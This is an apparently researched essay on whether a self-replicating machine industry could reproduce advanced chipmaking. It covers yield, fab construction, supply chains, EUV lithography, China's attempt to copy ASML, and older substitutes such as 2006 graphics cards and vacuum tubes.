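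For 98% of ten-piece packages to be assembled correctly, each piece has to be attached correctly about 99.8% of the time. A single bad joint can ruin a package full of expensive chips that all worked beforehand. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) reports that the shortage of capacity for packaging processes like CoWoS is one of the biggest constraints on the output of AI accelerators. A replicator that could copy only the processor fab couldn't use the processors it made, because it would have no way to package them.

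### Two calculations of yield

Many of the chips on a wafer don't work. Yield, the share that do, depends mainly on the defect density D, the average number of fatal flaws per square centimetre. A chip of area A has A × D flaws on average. If the flaws land at random and independently of one another, the probability that a chip has none at all is

yield = e<sup>−AD</sup>

For a chip of 8 cm² and a defect density of 0.1 per cm², AD is 0.8 and the yield is e<sup>−0.8</sup>, or about 45%. A 30-centimetre wafer holds about 65 chips of this size, so about 29 of them work. The table shows how much more defects reduce the yield of large chips than of small ones.

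| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.03% |

At one defect per cm², a fab would have to process nearly 50 wafers to get one working accelerator chip, while more than a third of its small chips would work. Real yields tend to be somewhat better than the formula predicts. Defects often cluster, which leaves more chips untouched, and designers include spare circuits so that the manufacturer can switch off a faulty block and still sell the chip.

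The other calculation counts steps instead of defects. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds for 99.9% of chips, the share that survives all of them is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. At 99.99% per step, about 90% survive. At 99%, only about one chip in 23,000 does. Both calculations describe the same losses, so multiplying their results would count those losses twice. An average of 0.8 flaws on the 8 cm² chip corresponds to a success rate of 99.92% at each of 1,000 steps.

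The industry took decades to get this good. Intel (1998), the American chipmaker, gave round figures for 1975 and 1997 in its technology journal. In 1975, 40% of wafers made it through the production line, 40% of the chips on them worked, and 90% of those survived assembly and testing, for an overall yield of about 14%. By 1997 the three figures were 90%, 85% and 99%, for an overall yield of about 76%, even though chips had become five times larger and their features eight times finer.

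### Why yield can't simply be written down

Improvements like these come mostly from running wafers through the fab. A chip may fail because of a mistake at any of the 1,000 steps, or because two steps are each within their limits but don't work together. The final test may come months after the cause. Engineers guess what went wrong, change something for one batch of wafers, and wait. They can test many changes in parallel, and inspection along the way gives them earlier hints, but a full trial takes as long as a wafer's trip through the fab. If that is three months, engineers can run only four full trials in sequence each year.

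Even if a replicator had a written description of every tool and setting in a fab, the equivalent of von Neumann's tape, the description would leave out some conditions that affect yield because nobody knew they mattered. Von Neumann could assume that the same description always produces the same machine because the parts in his reservoir were identical, but no two fabs have identical surroundings.

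In the 1980s, whenever Intel moved a new technology or product from development to manufacturing, performance dropped and then recovered. The graph of yield over time always had the same shape, which people at the company called the "Intel U". This happened partly because engineers at the receiving plant used the move to introduce newer tools or better settings. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, looked back at one of these generations of chips and concluded that uncontrolled engineering innovation can limit output during a transfer.

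The company's solution was a method it named "Copy Exactly!". As Intel describes it, the new plant copies everything from the development plant, including the equipment, suppliers, plumbing, clean room and training methods. Engineers matched the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They compared the two plants at four levels, starting with the gases, temperatures and pressures that went into each tool, then the result of each step, then simple test structures, and finally the finished chips. When something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else.

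Barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water had become important variables, and in one case the length of a cooling hose had a catastrophic effect. Steven Megli, who helped run an Intel fab in Chandler, Arizona, told a reporter that a difference in humidity alone can change yield substantially. His team spent weeks matching Chandler's air quality to that of the development plant in Oregon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level*.

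With this method, two new factories matched the original plant's yield from the start. When a subtle fault appeared in the metal wiring, engineers took only about a week to trace it to a typing error in one recipe, because so little else differed between the plants.

This evidence shows that people can copy an extremely complicated process faithfully, and software might be even better at following a recipe without tinkering. But Intel's engineers always had a working original to compare the copy with. They visited both plants, measured the differences and asked the people who had developed the process. A machine industry could do much the same if it built its second fab next to its first, but a seed that arrived somewhere new with only a description would have to find out how its own air, water and hoses affected the yield.

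### What a new fab costs in money and time

TechSpot estimates that building and equipping a fab for TSMC's newest chips, made with its 2 nm process, costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Most of the money goes to equipment. In 1998, when a large fab cost a few billion dollars, Intel was already worried about future fabs costing $20 billion.

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a CSET study, found that the about 635 fabs built worldwide between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*.

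TSMC's project in Phoenix, Arizona, shows how long a fab can take when an experienced owner builds in a new country. TSMC announced a $12 billion plant in May 2020 and started construction in April 2021, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*. The first fab reached high-volume production of 4 nm chips in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). It took about three and a half years from the start of construction, nearly twice the worldwide average, to reach high-volume production with a process TSMC already ran in Taiwan.

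The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab is complete, and the company expects high-volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). The fab will make 3 nm chips, a generation behind the 2 nm chips that TSMC's Taiwanese fabs will by then have been making for nearly two years.

Part of the delay comes from permits, working hours and inexperience rather than the difficulty of making chips. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where it costs twice as much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, Exyte attributes the difference to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock. Robots could work at night but might still have to wait for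 permits. TSMC has also become faster with practice. According to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), it used to need about six quarters to set up a fab abroad and now needs four or five, because it has learned how to deal with local suppliers, regulations and project management. The same article describes the first Arizona fab as an exception that took up to three years to build.

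TSMC is expanding in Arizona despite the expense. According to *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (NOWnews, 2026), the company says its fabs abroad will reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026, and perhaps by three or four in later years. TSMC can absorb this because its margin is about 66%, and it has now pledged $265 billion for Arizona. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third fab will start receiving its equipment in September 2027 and that workers are preparing the site for a fourth.

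A harder test is whether a newcomer can do this. Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX are planning their own chip factory, Terafab, in Texas. Observer reports that Musk hopes for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he acknowledges the schedule is very uncertain. TSMC has discussed working with Terafab, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to operate any fab they shared. If Terafab succeeds on schedule without TSMC, the knowledge needed to run a fab will look easier to acquire than the industry's history suggests. But even Terafab can hire experienced engineers and order its machines from existing suppliers.

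### Everything behind the fab

Intel and TSMC copied their fabs by buying the same kinds of equipment and materials. A system that copied itself without outside help would also have to copy the suppliers, which would require at least the following.

- It would need plants for ultrapure gases and for chemicals such as hydrogen fluoride, nitric acid and phosphoric acid. The raw materials for the whole industry span a large part of the periodic table, as Khan and colleagues point out.
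- It would need photoresists, which are specific to each kind of lithography. Japanese companies had about 90% of this market.
- It would need masks. Each one works for a single chip design, and making it takes a nearly flawless blank plate, an electron-beam or laser machine to write the pattern, and further tools to inspect and repair the result.
- It would need the machines in the fab and the machines that make them. There are dozens of categories of chipmaking equipment, and each has its own suppliers of lenses, pumps, valves and motors. These machines also contain chips, so the first new fab would depend on the output of an old one.
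- It would need design software and reusable blocks of circuitry. These are files and therefore easy to copy, although thousands of engineers work on keeping them up to date.
- It would need a suitable site. CSET's *No Permits, No Fabs* lists a large plot of land with little seismic activity, reliable water and electricity, transport, skilled workers, and room for suppliers nearby. A large fab can draw 100 megawatts or more, so the power plant belongs on the list as well.

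Some of the businesses on this list are small. In 2019, according to Khan and colleagues, the world market for crystal-growing furnaces was worth $21 million, and the market for machines that mark wafers with identification codes was worth $500,000, all of it supplied by one American company. A chipmaker can buy one of these machines and not need another for years, but a replicator would have to maintain the ability to make it, however seldom it was needed. Not all of these small items are difficult to make. Khan and colleagues think other countries could easily learn to make the marking machines, but someone would still have to learn to make every item on a very long list.

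In 2019, no country had everything needed to make advanced chips, so George Friedman's point that American factories can make more factories does not apply to these chips. American companies contributed 39% of the value in the semiconductor supply chain that year, more than those of any other country. Yet the United States had no major wafer producer of its own and couldn't make the most advanced lithography machines, which came from the Netherlands. The smallest known group that can make advanced chips from raw materials includes companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and also uses materials from China.

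China's attempt to build its own chip industry is the closest thing to an experiment in copying this network without its owners' help. CSET found that money was not the main shortage, since the subsidies probably exceeded what the young toolmaking industry could absorb. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* explains that inspecting foreign machines, taking them apart and stealing designs would all help, but that Chinese companies also gained from the few engineers who came home from foreign toolmakers, often straight into top jobs. Even with a working tool, a toolmaker needs years of cooperation with a fab to reach the yield and speed that chipmakers demand. A 2025 CSET update found that China had made little progress in lithography over five years despite government support (Fang, 2025, *China Faces Critical Chokepoint in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank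 Says*).

Export controls make this an imperfect experiment, because they denied China parts and machines as well as knowledge. Much tacit knowledge may also be unwritten only because nobody needed to write it down, and a fab full of sensors might be able to record much of it. Those records would help a replicator operate the tools, but it would still have to collect the know-how for making them from the hundreds of other companies that hold it.

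The size of the present supply chain doesn't prove that making advanced chips requires one this large. Companies specialise because they can trade, and nobody has had a commercial reason to find the smallest set of factories that could make an advanced chip on its own. A designer who cared only about closure might accept slower tools, fewer materials and lower yields.

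## The lithography machine as a possible prototype

The lithography machine, which prints the circuit patterns, looks more like an early self-copying computer than any other machine in a fab. It uses chips to control the printing of new ones. Its mask is a description that it copies thousands of times, and computers work out the masks for the next chips. Someone who expects machines to make their own hardware might call it a prototype and say that the process has already begun.

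The suggestion that the lithography machine is a prototype of self-replicating hardware is informal, and it doesn't seem to have a well-known defender in print. Online discussions of the singularity sometimes treat EUV lithography as a step towards a singularity through nanotechnology, but this is because of how finely the machine can print, which doesn't imply that it can copy itself. Schmidhuber (2026) writes in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI also improves the way it improves itself, will take self-improving hardware in the physical world as well as self-improving software. If he is right, it matters whether any existing machine is a start towards such hardware, and the lithography machine is an obvious one to examine.

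### How the machine prints a layer

ASML, a Dutch company in Veldhoven, is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. They print with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth that of the previous generation. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026) and The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* describe the main steps, which are roughly as follows.

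1. A generator shoots tiny droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber. imec, a Belgian research centre that works with ASML, puts the rate at 100,000 a second, while other accounts give 50,000.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse vaporises it. The tin becomes a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. At nearly 220,000 °C, it gives off EUV light.
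3. A curved mirror gathers the light and passes it to more mirrors, which spread it over a narrow strip of the mask. Lenses are useless because glass absorbs EUV light. So does air, which is why the light has to travel through a vacuum.
4. The mask is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing material wherever the pattern should be dark. The light it reflects carries the pattern.
5. More mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer, which has a coating of photoresist.
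6. The wafer lies on a moving table, called a stage. The stage carries the wafer through the strip of light while the mask moves in step with it, four times as fast. When one area is finished, the stage moves the wafer to the next and the machine prints the same pattern again.

While the machine prints one wafer, it measures the next on a second stage. Sensors map the height of the surface and find the marks that show where the earlier layers are. Computers use these measurements to correct the focus and position during the exposure. They also have to time the laser pulses to hit the droplets, which arrive 50,000 times a second, or one every 20 microseconds.

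### Resolution and lost light

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print depends on a short formula:

smallest feature = k<sub>1</sub> × λ / NA

The smallest feature is the width of one line in a dense pattern of equal lines and gaps. λ is the wavelength, and NA is the numerical aperture, which increases with the width of the cone of light that the optics can focus. The factor k<sub>1</sub> covers everything else, including the mask design, the angle of the lighting and the quality of the resist. For such a pattern, k<sub>1</sub> can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure.

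Most EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, and the newest, which ASML calls high-NA, have one of 0.55. With a realistic k<sub>1</sub> of 0.32, the older machines can print features of about 13 nm (0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33). The high-NA machines can print features of about 8 nm (0.32 × 13.5 / 0.55), which is also The Economist's figure. The table also includes the best of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines that came before EUV.

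| Machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Limit at k<sub>1</sub> = 0.25 | Smallest feature in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV with water under the lens | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm |

None of these features is as small as 3 nm, although chipmakers sell "3 nm" chips. Process node names once matched real dimensions but are now mostly marketing.

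Raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 makes features 40% narrower, so nearly three times as many fit into the same area. This required ASML to use mirrors twice as large and ten times as heavy. The new machine weighs about 150 tonnes and costs about $350 million. It also exposes only half as much area at a time, so a chip as large as an AI accelerator would need two exposures that join up exactly. imec adds that engineers had to rework the photoresist, the etching and the measuring tools to match the finer patterns. So when one machine in the chain improves, several others have to change.

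The mirrors also waste most of the light. Each one is a stack of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and even this reflects only about 70% of the EUV light that reaches it. If the light reflects eleven times on its way from the plasma to the wafer, counting the mask, the share that arrives is

0.7<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.02

or about 2%, before subtracting what the dark parts of the mask absorb. This is why the plasma has to be so bright. It also means that small flaws in the mirrors have large effects. With mirrors that reflect 65% instead of 70%, less than 0.9% of the light would arrive, and the machine would take more than twice as long to expose each wafer. Anyone who copied the machine with slightly worse mirrors would get a much slower machine.

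### The case for calling it a prototype

The best part of the argument is about who or what designs the masks. At these sizes, a mask with the desired pattern would print a different pattern on the wafer, because light rounds the corners, shortens lines at their ends, and makes neighbouring lines distort each other.

Computational lithography solves this problem in reverse. The software starts with the target pattern T and a first guess at the mask, M. A physical model predicts the pattern P(M) that this mask would print. The software adjusts M to reduce the difference between P(M) and T, and repeats until the difference is small enough. The finished mask can look quite unlike the circuit, with extra notches at the corners and bars that are too thin to print but sharpen the lines beside them.

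An advanced chip needs dozens of masks, some with billions of shapes, so designing them takes far more computation than people could do by hand. In 2023 Nvidia introduced cuLitho, software that runs these calculations on its accelerators. Accelerators can now help design the masks for their own successors, and faster accelerators can do it better or sooner.

The machine also depends on chips in a more ordinary way, as the pandemic chip shortage showed. In 2021, industry sources said that some makers of chipmaking equipment were themselves short of chips, according to TechRadar's *The global chip shortage has created a shortage of...chipmaking machines*. The clearest evidence for lithography specifically came in January 2022, when ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, described a "daily fight" to secure chips. ASML's suppliers bought most of these chips, and ASML had a team that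 telephoned chipmakers on their behalf, according to Bloomberg's *Chip Linchpin ASML Joins Carmakers Warning of Vicious Cycle* (2022).

By May 2022, some chipmakers were waiting two or three years for new equipment that used to arrive within months. Fitch (2022) reported in *Global Chip Shortage's Latest Worry* that Microchip Technology, an American chipmaker, had begun moving equipment makers to the top of its priority list. So chips and lithography machines are each needed to make the other.

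The loop also produces far more than it consumes. *Chipping in for equipment suppliers*, from the industry's trade association, SEMI, gives the example of a machine that tests field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Building the tester takes about 80 FPGAs. It can then test about 320,000 a year, 4,000 times as many as it took to build, and at that rate it tests 80 in a little over two hours.

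This comparison overstates the tester's contribution, because hundreds of other machines had to make those 320,000 chips first. But the surplus is large even when those machines are counted. Suppose a whole production line has 500 machines with 100 FPGAs in each, which is SEMI's rough figure for many of the machines that process wafers. The line would need 50,000 FPGAs, which it could make in less than two months at a rate of 320,000 a year. If chips were the only thing a chip factory needed, the industry could multiply very quickly.

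Even during the chip shortage, chips weren't ASML's only supply problem. Techzine's *ASML warns of long-term shortage of chip manufacturing machines* reported that Wennink also complained about lenses. The German optics company Carl Zeiss could not make enough of them to meet demand. A lithography machine can print thousands of chips for use in other lithography machines, but it can't make the lenses those machines also need.

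### Testing the claim against von Neumann's design

A prototype usually does the whole job, but badly. The RepRap printer is a prototype replicator in this sense because it makes some of the parts for another RepRap. So is a lathe, which can cut screws and spindles for a second lathe. An EUV machine does only one of the job's many steps, though it does that step very well.

The lithography machine most resembles the copier in von Neumann's replicator, which also has a constructor and a controller. It reproduces the marks on a mask without interpreting them, and it can do so thousands of times. But von Neumann's copier makes a new tape that the next machine can read, while the lithography machine leaves a pattern a quarter of the size in a layer of resist, which can't be used as a mask. A separate mask-writing machine has to make each new mask.

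A set of masks also leaves out the lithography machine itself. In von Neumann's extended scheme, the tape describes both the replicator D and a by-product F, but the masks describe only F, the chip. They contain no information about how to make a mirror, a laser or a stage, and the lithography machine couldn't follow such instructions anyway, because it has no constructor.

The lithography machine also compares poorly with von Neumann's machine at the level of parts. Burks describes that machine as consisting of a handful of elementary parts, though most of them have rough equivalents in a lithography machine or elsewhere in a fab.

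| Von Neumann's part | Rough modern equivalent | What the lithography machine contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and delay elements | Transistors and memory | Prints their patterns, while other machines form them |
| Sensor | Cameras and position sensors | Prints patterns for the chips inside |
| Muscle | Motors that move the stages | Nothing beyond the chips that control them |
| Cutter | Etching machines and wafer saws | Shows the etcher where to cut |
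| Welder | Machines that deposit metal and join chips | Shows where some of the metal goes |
| Girder | Frames and vacuum vessels | Nothing |

Even in the first row, the machine makes no transistors. An exposure only leaves a pattern in the wafer's resist, and other machines do the etching, wiring, packaging and remaining steps. *Meeting the challenge of the global chip shortage through collaboration* (Timings, 2021), an article for ASML's website, calls the company's systems "just one piece" of this process.

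Almost all the parts of ASML's lithography machines come from other companies, according to Works in Progress, which puts the number of suppliers at more than 5,000. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, according to Timings. The mirrors come from Germany, where each takes months to make, and the vessel in which the lasers hit the tin comes from San Diego. ASML chose to rely on suppliers in the 1980s because it lacked the money, people and time to build everything itself.

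If an EUV machine contains 1,000 chips of all kinds, and gets full credit for making them even though it only prints their patterns, then it makes 1,000 of its 100,000 parts, a closure of roughly 1%. The studies of lunar factories dealt with the problem of getting from 96% or 99% closure to 100%.

Even 1% is probably too high. SEMI lists the chips that equipment makers need, including microcontrollers, power-management chips, sensors and power amplifiers. Manufacturers make most chips like these with older lithography machines because the chips don't need 13 nm features. An EUV machine therefore prints few of the chips in its own cabinets, and the loop from chips to lithography machines and back depends mainly on older, cheaper equipment.

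The equipment needed to make the parts adds to the difficulty. To produce mirrors for the high-NA machine, Zeiss first had to build new machines solely to measure how smooth the mirrors were, according to MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard*. This matches the procedure in NASA's 1980 study, where adding a part to the list also adds the equipment for making it. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its flaws would be only millimetres high, according to Works in Progress. The machines that measure such surfaces are also precision instruments with their own suppliers.

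No single machine in a network has to copy itself, so a defender of the idea could call this test unfair. Metzger's lunar industry, for example, makes everything it needs without containing any self-replicators. A lithography machine could be an essential member of such a network, but so could a quartz furnace or a vacuum pump, and nobody calls those prototypes. If the network is what replicates, the prototype is the whole chip industry together with its suppliers, and people still do much of the work in it.

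### Better chips and slow machines

Better accelerators allow better calculations, which allow better masks, which allow better accelerators. In this loop, machines help to improve machines, which is closer to Good's argument about design than to replication. Each round can start with better chips than the last, even if people build every lithography machine by hand.

The history of EUV suggests that this feedback can be slow. According to MIT Technology Review, ASML spent 17 years and $6.5 billion on research and development before it shipped EUV machines in quantity in 2017. The project took that long even though its engineers had far more computing power at the end than at the start. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew more than 300-fold during that time.

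Much of that time went into problems that computers couldn't solve on their own. Tin from the exploding droplets settled on the nearest mirror and made it less reflective. Switching from one laser pulse to two made the light source more efficient and more stable. Later, engineers from ASML and TSMC redesigned the generator to make droplets half the size, which gave just as much EUV light with far less debris. The two companies were aiming for a machine that could process 500 wafers a day for a month, which would take at least a month to confirm.

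More computing may still have helped, since EUV might have taken 30 years or failed without it. Better simulation might also shorten the next such project. One candidate is a "hyper-NA" machine, with a numerical aperture above 0.7, which ASML is studying. Jos Benschop, ASML's head of technology, told The Economist in 2025 that one could arrive in five to ten years if customers wanted it. His forecast is for one more generation of machines, developed by thousands of experienced engineers with an established supply chain.

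### China's attempt to copy it

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype copy of ASML's EUV machine without the company's help. The report relies on anonymous sources with knowledge of the project, and the Chinese authorities did not respond to it. Under pressure from the United States, the Netherlands has kept ASML from exporting EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one to a Chinese customer.

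The laboratory completed the machine in early 2025, six years into a government drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Thousands of engineers across China took part. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, coordinated the firms and research institutes that employed them. Former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired, led the work, and at least one received an identity card with a false name. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019 with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The people who spoke to Reuters said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers.

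The team salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer, and used restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took apart components of EUV and DUV machines and tried to put them back together. A camera filmed each desk, and anyone who reassembled a component got a bonus. This looks like a systematic effort to record the knowledge that a blueprint leaves out. According to Works in Progress, an ASML engineer once told the founder of Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese lithography company, that blueprints would not be enough to copy ASML's products.

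The resulting prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor. The team tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a bus, and made its version many times larger to get more power. When Reuters reported on it, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Its main weakness was the optics, since the researchers had struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

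News since then has been mostly about intentions and components. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but didn't say when they would be ready, according to iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Reports the same month described a prototype light source that the startup Langdao Silex had shown at a trade fair in Shanghai. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and expects to bring the product to market in three to five years. It hasn't explained whether the 90% is measured by number, value or something else.

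Langdao Silex claims that its EUV source produces more than 15 watts. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, which relays an analysis by Tom's Hardware, compares this with the 250-watt class of source that ASML introduced in 2018 and 2019 and has since improved on. The real gap is probably wider than a factor of 17, because ASML measures power after the first mirror has collected the light, while the Chinese figure seems to refer to the light at the plasma. Langdao Silex's other numbers fit that reading, since a 1,000-watt laser that converts a little over 2% of its energy into EUV light would produce about 20 watts at the plasma. All of the figures for the Chinese source come from the company, which didn't switch it on at the fair.

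Experts disagree about how far China has to go. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese machine was "no doubt" technically feasible and that the only question was when. China has the advantage of knowing that EUV works. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States to lift its restrictions. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also says that China has very far to go. He has an interest in saying so, because he argues that Chinese customers have little reason to develop their own machines while they can still buy from ASML.

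The disagreement matters for replication because it concerns whether copying is much faster than inventing. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed 18 years later, in 2019. If China's prototype makes chips in 2030, going from prototype to chips will have taken five years, and the whole effort since 2019 about eleven. In that case, having an original to copy would have saved a great deal of time. If China has no viable machine until after 2036, it will have needed at least 17 years, about as long as ASML spent on development before its breakthrough in 2017.

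As a test of replication, the project had some handicaps that a machine industry might not face. Its engineers worked in secret, under false names, in teams that weren't allowed to know about each other's work, and they had to buy parts through middlemen. A replicator with the cooperation of ASML and Zeiss would avoid all of this. But the Chinese team had former ASML employees, pieces of ASML's machines and the support of a large industrial economy. It was also copying only one of the dozens of kinds of machine in a fab, and only part of that machine, since it used salvaged parts.

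China has done better with DUV machines, which use lenses and are a generation simpler. It started mass-producing its own in 2026, as The Straits Times (2026) reported, citing a source, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*. But *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation, which reported that the most advanced Chinese model uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the investigation is right, even this simpler machine relies on imported lenses, as ASML's machines do.

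## Simpler chips and smaller factories

A replicator could do without EUV, and without much else in a modern fab, if simpler chips were enough. Most of its chips, such as those that control motors and valves, would be simple anyway. The AI that plans the work is more demanding. Today it runs on accelerators that only the most advanced fabs can make, but older hardware could do the same calculations with more power and silicon.

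### Replacing one accelerator with graphics cards from 2006

Nvidia released the GeForce 8800 GTX graphics card in November 2006. Its chip was made with a 90 nm process, which doesn't need EUV. *The NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GPU* (Lindholm and Oberman, 2007) lists 681 million transistors on 470 square millimetres of silicon, 768 megabytes of memory and a typical power draw of 150 watts. A 2008 Nvidia technical brief rates the card at 518 billion arithmetic operations a second.

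Nvidia's B200 accelerator, announced in 2024, has a specified speed of about 2,250 trillion operations a second and draws up to 1,000 watts. By simple division, matching that speed would take about 4,340 of the old cards. They would draw about 650 kilowatts, or 650 times as much as the B200, not counting cooling and the computers that house them.

That comparison understates the 8800's relative performance, because the B200 reaches its top speed with 16-bit numbers, while the 8800 calculates with more precise 32-bit ones. AI models rarely need the extra precision. The number of old cards needed also depends on what they have to match.

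| Measure | One 8800 GTX | One B200 | Cards needed | Their power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, each chip's usual format | 518 billion | 2,250 trillion | 4,340 | 650 kW |
| Operations per second, 32-bit on both | 518 billion | 75 trillion | 145 | 22 kW |
| Memory | 0.768 GB | 180 GB | 234 | 35 kW |
| Memory speed | 86 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s | 93 | 14 kW |
| Connection to other chips | 6.4 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 281 | 42 kW |

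The old card's rated speed is also generous, because it counts three operations per core in every clock cycle. Nvidia's brief describes near-full-speed use of the third operation as an improvement in the next generation. At two operations per cycle, matching the B200's 16-bit speed would take about 6,500 cards.

Old chips don't necessarily make an AI think slowly. Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights, stored in 140 gigabytes. To produce each word, the hardware has to read all the weights once, which takes a B200 about 17 milliseconds. The model would fit on 183 of the old cards. If they worked one after another, each word would take 1.6 seconds. If they all worked on every layer together, reading the weights would take only 9 milliseconds, but the cards would have to exchange results perhaps 160 times per word. At a tenth of a millisecond per exchange, each word would take 25 milliseconds,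 not much longer than on the B200. At one millisecond per exchange, it would take about 170. Nvidia's system for linking these cards joined only two or three, so the replicator would need a better network.

The 183 cards draw 27 kilowatts, and they fall much further behind the B200 on heavier workloads. Each time a B200 reads a model's weights, it can use them for many conversations at once, and training a model keeps its arithmetic units similarly busy. For that kind of work, the replicator would need closer to the 4,340 cards.

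It would also have to make far more silicon. A 30-centimetre wafer holds about 120 of the old chips. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 75 of those work, by the yield formula, so 4,340 cards take 58 wafers. A B200 contains two chips of about 8 cm² each, and at the same defect density one wafer supplies about 14 B200s. The older process therefore needs about 800 times as many wafers for the same 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly 30 times as many for 32-bit.

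Engineers could narrow the gap by designing a 90 nm chip for AI, since the 8800 uses silicon for graphics and for precision that AI doesn't need. Such a chip would probably use between 20 and 650 times as much energy as a modern accelerator for the same work. At the low end, replacing 100,000 accelerators would take more than 2 gigawatts, the output of about two large nuclear reactors. That is expensive but possible, particularly for a replicator that can also build power stations. In return, the replicator would no longer have to make EUV mirrors and tin-plasma light sources, though it would still have to make lenses, masks, photoresists and ultrapure silicon.

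### Ellery's vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery's lunar replicator would use vacuum tubes, a much older technology. In each tube, a hot tungsten wire gives off electrons, which cross a vacuum to a nickel plate. A small voltage on a nickel grid between them controls how many get through, so the tube can switch or amplify a current as a transistor does. Ellery explains in *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications* that the metals could come from nickel-iron meteorites and the glass from a common lunar mineral. He considers chipmaking impossible with lunar resources because it needs scarce reagents, extreme temperatures and tightly controlled surroundings. *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion.

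Vacuum tubes are bulky and use a lot of power. ENIAC, an American computer from the 1940s, had almost 17,500 of them, weighed over 25 tonnes and used 150 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilograms and 8.6 watts per tube, including the supporting parts. At those rates, replacing every transistor in an 8800 chip with a tube would take nearly a million tonnes of equipment and 5.8 gigawatts.

Ellery agrees that a conventional computer made of tubes is impractical, so he proposes analogue neural networks instead. Each artificial neuron is a small circuit in which resistors set how much each input voltage counts and an amplifier combines the inputs into an output. A 3D printer would make these circuits by following a program stored in magnetic rings that hold one bit each. Ellery cites proofs that a network of only nine neurons can, in principle, compute anything a conventional computer can. But the proofs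 rely on unlimited time and perfectly precise values, so they don't establish how large a useful network has to be.

A large neural network built from vacuum tubes would be enormous. Ellery's adjustable resistor uses two tubes, so a model with 70 billion adjustable weights would need 140 billion tubes for the weights alone. If they used as much power per tube as ENIAC did, they would draw 1.2 terawatts, about a third of the world's average electricity output. Smaller tubes would use less power. Fixed resistors would need no tubes, but the network couldn't learn.

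Ellery's experiments were much smaller. He simulated a tube-based network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. Each part worked separately, but the assembled network failed to update its weights in training, possibly because of the adjustable resistors. He then built a different analogue network that steered a small rover around obstacles. It relied on imported chips, with ordinary transistor amplifiers in the network and an Arduino board controlling the motors, and a person adjusted the weights by hand.

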